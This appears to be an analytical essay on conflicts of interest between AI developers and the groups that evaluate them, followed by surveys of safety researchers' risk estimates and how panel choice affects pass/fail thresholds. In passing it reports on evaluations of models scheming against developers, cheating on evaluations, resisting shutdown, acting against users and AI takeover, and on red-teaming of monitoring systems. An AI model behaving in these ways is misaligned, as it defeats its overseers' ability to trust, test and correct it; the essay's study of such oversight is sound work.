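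Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that investigates AI incidents and builds tools for studying how models behave. Goodfire is a company that does interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Goodfire will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests that it wants to remain a separate company, but it still looks more like a supplier to OpenAI than a check on it.

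### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. This rules out the most direct way a developer could buy a favorable review. METR can still take money from AI investors who work elsewhere, and its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the AI investor Eric Schmidt.

Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic matters more because his money supports so much AI safety work. Bass (2026), a commentator who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, says the stake grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. A rise of that size is plausible, since investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and Gyges called it a trillion-dollar business in September 2026. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds the shares, so the gain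 could give Coefficient Giving much more to spend on AI safety groups.

METR's incomplete list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but Gyges finds two indirect links. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began, and METR's more recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood where the RAND money would end up, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

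These links give METR only a weak reason to soften any one report on Anthropic. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, Good Ventures would lose about $77 million on paper, based on Bass's figure. Only a small part of that loss could ever reach METR through Coefficient Giving and RAND, and METR would lose far more if outsiders caught it hiding a danger. The shares could have a larger effect over many years, because the foundation's wealth affects which evaluation groups grow and which researchers can make a career in the field.

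Redwood's link to the shares is more direct, since Coefficient Giving pays it without an intermediary. But Redwood investigated OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If the shares influenced Redwood at all, they would have given it a reason to be hard on OpenAI.

Stan makes a different argument, that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If she is right, a safety scandal that sank Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares would also shrink the budgets of the people investigating it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the two companies complete their planned stock market listings. That projection covers all causes, so AI safety would get only some of the money.

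AI companies do give METR free use of their models, for which they normally charge by the token, a small unit of text. Gyges argues that METR cannot call itself financially independent while it accepts tokens worth millions of dollars, though Gyges is also sure that METR would never resell them. Anthropic supplied free tokens for METR's autumn assessment of the company, and METR used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Tokens used this way are like the desk an auditor borrows at a client's office. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and those are closer to a gift, because it would otherwise have to buy them or do less research.

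### Marriages, friendships and shared offices

METR has acknowledged, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the statement understates the problem, because METR would probably fail the standard for accountants.

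Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, the husband mentioned in the White House memo. He used to run Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. Gyges notes that METR thanked him by name in some of its early work and that several prominent METR employees once held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. Some of METR's evaluators may therefore be assessing a company that employs both their former chief executive and his wife.

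Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing matters because it means the investigator was not judging a company that a spouse helped govern. But people usually discuss a board seat for some time before taking it. A fuller answer would include when OpenAI first approached Christiano and whether the investigator knew.

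The companies reply that the field is small and close-knit, which explains the ties but does not make a spouse's judgement easier to trust. METR's policy is to remove conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. These disclosures help readers only if they are specific. Readers cannot learn from a sentence about "some METR staff" whether the person who wrote a favourable paragraph has a partner at the company. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which would cost little compared with the trust it could win.

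### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

People also move between AI developers and the groups that evaluate them. An Anthropic employee left for METR in September 2026, the same month Amodei proposed METR as an evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives several examples from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. He later worked at the think tank CSET and at Longview Philanthropy, which also funds METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

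Bak-Coleman put these links into an interactive map with sources for each. He used AI extensively to build it and asks readers to report mistakes, so checking individual links is safer than relying on the overall picture. The map also shows the number of connections better than their importance. For example, unsold OpenAI shares would give an evaluator a strong reason to favour OpenAI, while an old advisory role at another nonprofit gives little reason to do so.

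The direction in which people move between companies and evaluators also matters. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for METR may still have friends there, and perhaps shares, but has given up a job that the company could use as a reward. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by Anthropic has more reason to please it. Bak-Coleman complains that the evaluators' own independence standard overlooks pending job offers. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its agreements with evaluators cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company has at least recognised the problem.

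AI companies and safety officials defend the movement of staff by saying that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. A former insider does know which records to ask for and how a test can go wrong. But evaluators don't need to recruit everyone this way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and converting contractors to full-time staff. A team that mixed these recruits with former insiders would know how AI companies work, and not everyone on it would be judging old colleagues.

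Past collaboration also ties some evaluators to developers, though the critics say less about it. Apollo Research helped stress-test OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme against their developers, and it now has to assess whether OpenAI's training rewards scheming. METR prototyped the idea behind many developers' safety policies, which is that safeguards should grow stronger as models become more capable. It now reviews risk reports by some of those developers. In each case the evaluator may hesitate to find fault with an approach it helped develop.

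### What the companies let evaluators see and publish

Evaluators depend on the companies mainly for access. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to give METR access, and the agreement an evaluator negotiates determines how much it can learn and publish.

One review shows how weak METR's position could be. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The company let the reviewers publish without redactions, and they say its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. But a veto has the same drawback as the White House's control over government test reports, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked anything else.

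Anthropic gave up the veto in the terms it announced on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR employees access to its offices, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR can tell readers when material has been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

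METR's first report from its deeper access appeared three weeks later and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help Anthropic's competitors. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

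The redactions make METR's independence more important. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another team might have interpreted the same evidence differently. Readers cannot check which interpretation is better, so their main reason to accept METR's conclusion is their trust in METR.

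Developers do not always need to withhold so much. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The autumn report was about research progress, which is more commercially sensitive, so the difference does not show that Anthropic had become more secretive.

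OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are narrower than Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, without pay, to study how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

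Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This gap is important because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which provides oversight on behalf of the OpenAI foundation's board and also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not settled. This lets Transluce bypass the managers it is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI, and Christiano now sits on the foundation's board.

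Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

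| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | No veto, but can require redactions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and past test records | Can have non-public information removed; no published results on internal-only models |
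| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Models, training data and monitoring records within an agreed scope | Can ask for confidential information to be removed; must confirm employees' statements that Apollo cannot establish itself |

A company can also influence an evaluator through the prospect of future access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report at about the time OpenAI decides how much to show it next. So far, evaluators in this position have been willing to complain in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. METR also disclosed the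 heavy redactions at Anthropic. These complaints are some evidence of independence, though complaining about access is easier than calling a partner's model unsafe.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that access matters, but so do an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests. If tests were repeatable, rival groups could check the results, and these ties would matter less. Hugging Face is itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.

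### How far the critics' case goes

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the 35 work directly on evaluations. METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, so the relevant group may be larger than Gyges thinks. Even so, six people inside Anthropic can investigate a few well-chosen questions but cannot keep track of everything the company does.

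The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. The supervisors in Amodei's comparison work for a government, and a bank cannot tell them to leave. METR's main protection is that Anthropic made its commitment publicly and would have to explain expelling the evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such measures rest on the companies' goodwill and that this is not enough. Congress could meet this objection by requiring companies to admit evaluators, but the law would also need rules on independence, because the evaluators' friendships and funding would stay the same.

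Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage real regulation. The evidence of ties does not show Amodei's intent, and he has since given METR more freedom to publish than a company trying to escape scrutiny would need to.

Bak-Coleman's broader argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest. He applies METR's own test of what a reasonable outsider would think, and asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had similar ties to the groups that judged oil companies' environmental record. Placing a nonprofit between the two sides would not reassure many of them. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares to charities or that some employees have sold theirs, and answers that he objects to the structure as a whole. The argument is strong on whether the public will trust the evaluators, and a standard that few people trust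 may not last. It is weaker on whether the evaluators are accurate, because he maps the ties without identifying any verdict that they changed.

The political attacks draw on the same ties but make larger claims. Bass writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but the funding he describes comes from other organisations that depend on a foundation with Anthropic shares. That is a possible conflict of interest, but it does not put METR on Anthropic's payroll. He also calls Good Ventures the "overwhelming" funder of a network that he says includes METR. METR's known supporters are much more varied than this description suggests, even counting the $10 million from RAND.

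The Foundation for Freedom Online objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. The chief executive's views on immigration are irrelevant here, and RAND's federal income, if anything, makes it less dependent on private donors. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a similar accusation about organisations that publish warnings about AI. But "allies" is vague, and a donor who agrees with Anthropic may still want a harsh report on it.

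Most of these ties would make an evaluator too lenient. Someone who has friends at Anthropic, hopes to work there, or needs its permission to continue has a reason to pass its models. The ties therefore support the commercial version of the charge much more than the prediction that these experts would set a standard no developer could meet. The main pressure toward strictness comes from donors. They fund this work because they think the risk is serious, and they may lose interest if the evaluators keep finding little to worry about.

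Bass tries to combine the two. He argues that alarming reports advertise the power of Anthropic's models and hasten the regulation the company wants, so an evaluator can help Anthropic by raising the alarm. If he is right, METR should be alarmed about AI in general but gentle with Anthropic. METR's record does not fit this well. In May 2026, after reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) expected the company to make substantive changes to the public version. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR's list of its reviews, found several new vulnerabilities.

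### Evaluators whom the company pays

Critics who distrust groups with ties to effective altruism often prefer ordinary professional firms, and Anthropic has hired one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

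Accenture is a large commercial firm with many other clients, so it does not need a grant from Coefficient Giving or a good reputation among effective altruists. It could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small nonprofit might struggle if it lost access to its main subject. But Accenture's managers will want to keep a client worth this much, and Anthropic can decide how much more work to give them. METR avoids this conflict by refusing company money.

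Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI system for writing software. If Accenture's evaluators found that Anthropic's models could not be trusted to write software, they would be criticising a tool their own firm relies on. A heavy user has a reason to learn about hidden dangers, but it might prefer to learn about them in private. Anthropic said in its October statement that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to fully meet that test.

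Anthropic admitted part of the problem when it announced the agreement, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government but that neither arrangement existed yet. Apollo Research similarly justifies charging companies by saying that evaluators need fair pay until the field develops other mechanisms. Apollo at least promises to keep anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Accenture could not apply that rule, because the whole firm has a financial interest in Anthropic.

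## How alike are the views of AI safety researchers?

The ties between evaluators, donors and developers show that many of the available experts come from one community, but not that its members think alike. Safety researchers have fairly similar backgrounds, and nearly all think the risk is serious. However, they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent it. Those disagreements matter more for a standards panel than a shared background does, because people who went to the same universities can still reach opposite conclusions about a model.

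### Backgrounds and habits of thought

The most detailed figures on background come from effective altruism's own 2024 survey, which 2,078 people answered. Nolan and Forlini reported that respondents were mostly white, male, young and left-leaning. Left-leaning respondents outnumbered the 4.5% who leaned right by about 16 to one. The imbalance was greater in *EA Survey 2022*, where 76.6% of 3,567 respondents leaned left and 2.9% leaned right.

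Nobody has a full list of effective altruists, so the organisers can't tell how well the respondents represent them. Some of the imbalance is also normal for AI research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that 81% were men, a larger share than among effective altruists. An expert's party preference is also weak evidence of whether that expert would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster or insist on one in 100,000.

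How people enter the field probably shapes their judgement more. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In the typical path they sketch, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. Someone on this path hears many of the same arguments at every stage.

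Ahmed and colleagues explain how ideas spread, but they do not measure how many people hold each one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses their work to warn about intellectual monoculture, and notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds that the field's methods are narrow too, because its fellowships rarely teach research on human subjects. A panel of fellowship graduates might be better at probing a model than at finding out how people misuse or misunderstand it.

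How uniform the field looks also depends on who counts as a member. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, finds work on many kinds of risk and disputes the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential danger. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) defines the field more narrowly, tracing AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and treating AI ethics as a separate tradition. A regulator that recruited from the wider field would have a more varied pool of experts than the critics describe, though not all of them could test a frontier model.

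Funding has become more varied as well. Bak-Coleman cites a Princeton paper for the claim that many evaluation groups belong to an ecosystem that grew on effective altruist money. But *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU began to fund research. Investors have put about another $268 million into safety start-ups. This makes it easier for a researcher to disagree with Coefficient Giving and still find work, but it will not bring in many new opinions if governments fund the same people.

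Venkatesh Rao, a writer who has had friends in these circles for many years, says in *EA Safety* (2026) that people in them are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at doubting the framework that produces the numbers. If he is right, two researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 60% may still agree about which futures matter and what counts as evidence. Rao offers an observer's impression without measurements, but it is still a reason not to treat a wide range of estimates as proof of independent thinking.

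### How likely they think a catastrophe is

The newest survey of the community took place in February 2026, before a summit for people who work on existential risk. The organisers asked for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published. *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026) reports a median of 25%, with half of the answers between 14% and 50% and a full range of 5% to 95%.

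The answers vary widely, but they all come from people who are already worried. The lowest, 5%, matched the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. If a panel were drawn entirely from the summit, even its least worried member might be as worried as a typical AI researcher.

The survey probably misses some of the disagreement within AI safety. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with a particular set of views, which he thought made up perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. Another named several camps outside that group, including supporters of a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people around Anthropic, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An attendee thought about half of these camps were decently represented.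 MIRI's absence would matter most at the top of the range, since its staff gave much higher estimates than everyone else in an older survey of 44 safety researchers, *Existential risk from AI survey results*.

Individuals' public estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who is not part of the safety community. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

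These numbers often refer to different outcomes. One commenter on the summit survey, who posts as Buck, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives an extinction risk of about 9%. A list of estimates could therefore include him at 35% or at 9%, depending on its definition of catastrophe.

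AI researchers in general are less worried than AI safety researchers, although surveys differ on how much less. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 replies. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs were all more common answers. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

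Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers from leading AI venues in October 2023 for AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the 1,321 who answered the survey's most direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median probability of 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, which suggests more concern.

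All these results could be accurate. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Asking only for the top worry would miss that estimate, but asking about extinction may produce a number the respondent had never thought about before. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey words its questions in several ways and reports how much the wording changes the answers.

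Low response rates add to the uncertainty. About one in seven of those invited answered the 2023 survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed a sample of about 4% of the people they had emailed. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the researchers who didn't respond could still have been less worried than those who did. About 40% of respondents to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* gave a terrible outcome at least a 10% chance. Paul Christiano calculated in a comment on the paper that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond.

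A newer study found greater concern, partly because it used a broader definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 international AI experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, both far short of human extinction. Environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards. Experts can therefore see a serious risk of AI disasters without sharing the safety community's priorities.

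### What they want done

Researchers who are alarmed about AI do not all favor the same policies. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 survey respondents wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. They were divided over how much work should go into misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2032 tended to want more work on misalignment, and those who expected this later tended to want less.

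The growing concern about human power grabs does not fit the critics' picture well. Someone who fears an AI-enabled dictatorship has a reason to be wary of giving a government agency control over the most advanced models. They might still want strict safety tests, but would also care about who could abuse those tests.

The summit's attendees also disagreed about current models. Some thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour that training can produce. Others believed models were still meaningfully misaligned and that the same problems would be disastrous in more capable ones. A standards panel would have to answer nearly the same question.

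They did broadly agree that voluntary safety commitments need stronger governance and independent oversight. That gives the critics some support, because a panel of these people would probably favour regulation. But people who want oversight may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

The biggest disagreement is about whether to halt AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting it, at least for now. But some safety experts think campaigning for a pause was a mistake. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what the community had done wrong, some said it had advocated an unhelpful pause, and others said it had sped up the race between the leading AI companies by supporting them. Another common answer was that the community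 was too insular, so some of its members had made that complaint well before the White House took it up.

The experts interviewed also disagreed about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Four emphasised carelessness by companies that keep their models private, and one was more worried about people misusing open ones. A regulator worried about carelessness would inspect companies while they train and use their models, while a regulator worried about misuse would focus on whether to allow open releases, since nobody can take them back.

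The community also disagrees about working for AI companies. Connor Williams thinks the movement is too close to the industry, while the people around Anthropic are more comfortable with racing to build advanced AI, according to one commenter on the summit survey. A summit attendee took a middle position, writing that most safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the companies, "which is fine, but we should be doing more than that". A panel of company employees would probably reach different conclusions from a panel of people who had refused to work at those companies, even if both gave the same probability of catastrophe.

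### Selection and evidence

Safety researchers might agree that the risk is serious because the evidence persuaded them, or because people who doubted it never joined the field. Selection can produce agreement even without evidence. Suppose a thousand computer scientists guessed at random how large the risk is, and the hundred with the highest guesses went to work on AI safety. A survey of that hundred would find that nearly all of them considered the risk serious.

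Kestin and Soares found signs of selection and persuasion at one event, a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares presented the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, Kestin questioned him, and they polled the audience before and after. The 89 people who answered both times had chosen to come, and their median estimate of the risk was already between 40% and 60% before the talk, which points to selection. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

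The newcomers' change of mind shows that a talk can persuade people, but a good speaker can do that with weak evidence. Some may also have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Polling the same newcomers after a talk by an equally skilled sceptic would be more informative.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings, three of which warned about dangerous technology. The readings barely changed anyone's opinion, which suggests that experts do not easily give up their views in either direction. Only 87 people got far enough in the survey to be counted, however, so the test could have missed a small effect.

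Field also found that experts who had heard of "instrumental convergence" were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. It is just as plausible that the causation runs the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The correlation is also weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

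The safety researchers in Field's sample agreed strongly with one another. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. But there were only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their agreement may therefore reflect how they were recruited more than what experts think.

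Researchers could separate selection from evidence by following the same people for several years. The effective altruism survey did this for politics. Of 228 people who placed themselves on the left in 2022 and could be tracked to 2024, 61 had moved to the centre-left. Left-wing respondents were not much more likely than centrists to drop out of the survey, so changes of mind probably explain a good part of the movement's shift towards the centre. Researchers could similarly ask applicants to AI safety fellowships for their estimates of AI risk, then keep asking those who got in, those who did not, and those who later left the field.

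Until someone runs that study, the best evidence is people who changed their minds, such as Hinton and Bengio. AI researchers in general have also responded to events. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, their median date for machines that could outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Evidence that safety researchers lower their estimates after good news is thinner. Some summit attendees thought alignment was going better than feared, but the survey had no question about whether they had once been more pessimistic.

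### Forecasting records

Forecasts offer another test, because an ideology that ignored evidence should lead to bad predictions, and some forecasts of AI's abilities can already be checked. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, more than a decade earlier than forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected in 2021.

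That miss is evidence against dismissing rapid progress as hype, so it supports one of the safety community's main assumptions. But it is only one example, and Soares, as MIRI's president, had a reason to choose a striking one. It also doesn't show whether safety researchers had made better forecasts than anyone else.

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities does not show that someone is right about catastrophe. A forecaster could correctly predict that AI would solve hard mathematics problems and still be wrong that it would try to take over. Most forecasts of catastrophe run to 2100, so nobody can score them yet, but shorter ones are easier to test. Suppose a pessimist gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years and a sceptic gives 5%. The pessimist then gives survival a 30% chance and the sceptic gives it 95%, so if humanity survived and the forecast's conditions held, the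 result would favour the sceptic by about three to one.

Skilled forecasters also disagree about the risk of extinction. A commenter on the summit survey gives results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The middle 90% of their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, excluding seven answers of zero, ran from about one in a million to 37%. Superforecasters' records are a weak reason to trust them over safety researchers on this subject, though critics could cite the many low answers as a correction to the safety community. Skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

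A fairer way to test safety researchers for ideological bias would be to check their predictions about how AI systems go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the field's technical agenda in 2016, included "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The US government's testing centre now studies AI agents that cheat on evaluations, so the field was right to take the problem seriously. But it is harder to predict how often a problem will occur than to identify it. Before a new model is tested, safety researchers and sceptics could each write down how often they expect it to cheat or to resist being shut down. If a researcher kept predicting far more misbehaviour than the tests found, and never adjusted, that would be much better evidence of ideology than any survey of the field's ages or politics.

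## Would the choice of experts decide whether a model passes?

Experts who disagree about whether a model is "safe enough" may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, how much risk the model poses, or what to do when estimates of that risk are very uncertain, as they are for frontier models. A statute could set a looser risk threshold than the near-zero one critics tend to imagine safety experts insisting on, but that would not settle a disagreement about how much risk a model poses.

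### Threshold, estimate and uncertainty

In a hypothetical example, a law sets the threshold T at 1 in 10,000, and a model passes if P, its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, is lower than that. Two panels of experts study the same evidence. The first puts P at 1 in 100,000 and passes the model, while the second puts P at 1 in 100 and fails it. If legislators then decide that the law is too strict and raise T tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, neither verdict changes. The second panel would pass the model only if T rose to more than 100 times its original value.

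The choice of panel decides the result only when the threshold falls between the two panels' estimates. Both panels would pass a model that could barely write a working program, and both would fail one that had helped someone make a pathogen. The critics' worry therefore applies to models whose risk is disputed, and it covers more models when the estimates are further apart.

Uncertainty can change whether a model passes even when everyone agrees on the estimate. Suppose a panel estimates P at 1 in 30,000 but thinks the true figure could be ten times higher, or 1 in 3,000. Under the original law, the model passes if the panel uses its central estimate and fails if it uses the upper bound.

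| Figure the panel uses for P | T = 1 in 10,000 | T = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First panel: 1 in 100,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Second panel: 1 in 100 | Fail | Fail |
| Single panel, central estimate: 1 in 30,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Single panel, upper bound: 1 in 3,000 | Fail | Pass |

Raising the threshold T would let the model in the last row pass, so changing it does help when estimates are fairly close together. The margin works as a stricter threshold. With a tenfold margin, a model needs a central estimate below 1 in 100,000 to meet a legal limit of 1 in 10,000. An agency could introduce the margin in technical guidance that few legislators would read.

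A law could also use the average of the possibilities. An expert who is 99% sure the first panel is right and gives the second panel's view the remaining 1% has an average estimate of about 1 in 9,100. The model narrowly fails, even though this expert agrees almost entirely with the panel that passed it.

T and the rule for uncertainty depend largely on what the public will accept, so legislators can set them without knowing how a language model works. Only P requires experts, and even people who study AI give estimates of the overall danger that differ by far more than a factor of ten.

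Developers and evaluators rarely state P as a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July of that year, builds its argument from graded claims, such as that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Two reviewers could both accept that phrase while one meant 1 in 50 and the other meant 1 in 50,000. To compare the claim with a numerical threshold, a regulator would have to ask each reviewer what probability they meant.

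### What a fixed test can settle

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours about a defendant, even though rumours are sometimes informative. Such rules make scientists slower to reach the truth, but allow them to establish facts that people accept whatever they believed beforehand. She has some sympathy for the view that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, although she is much more worried about AI than people who hold that view.

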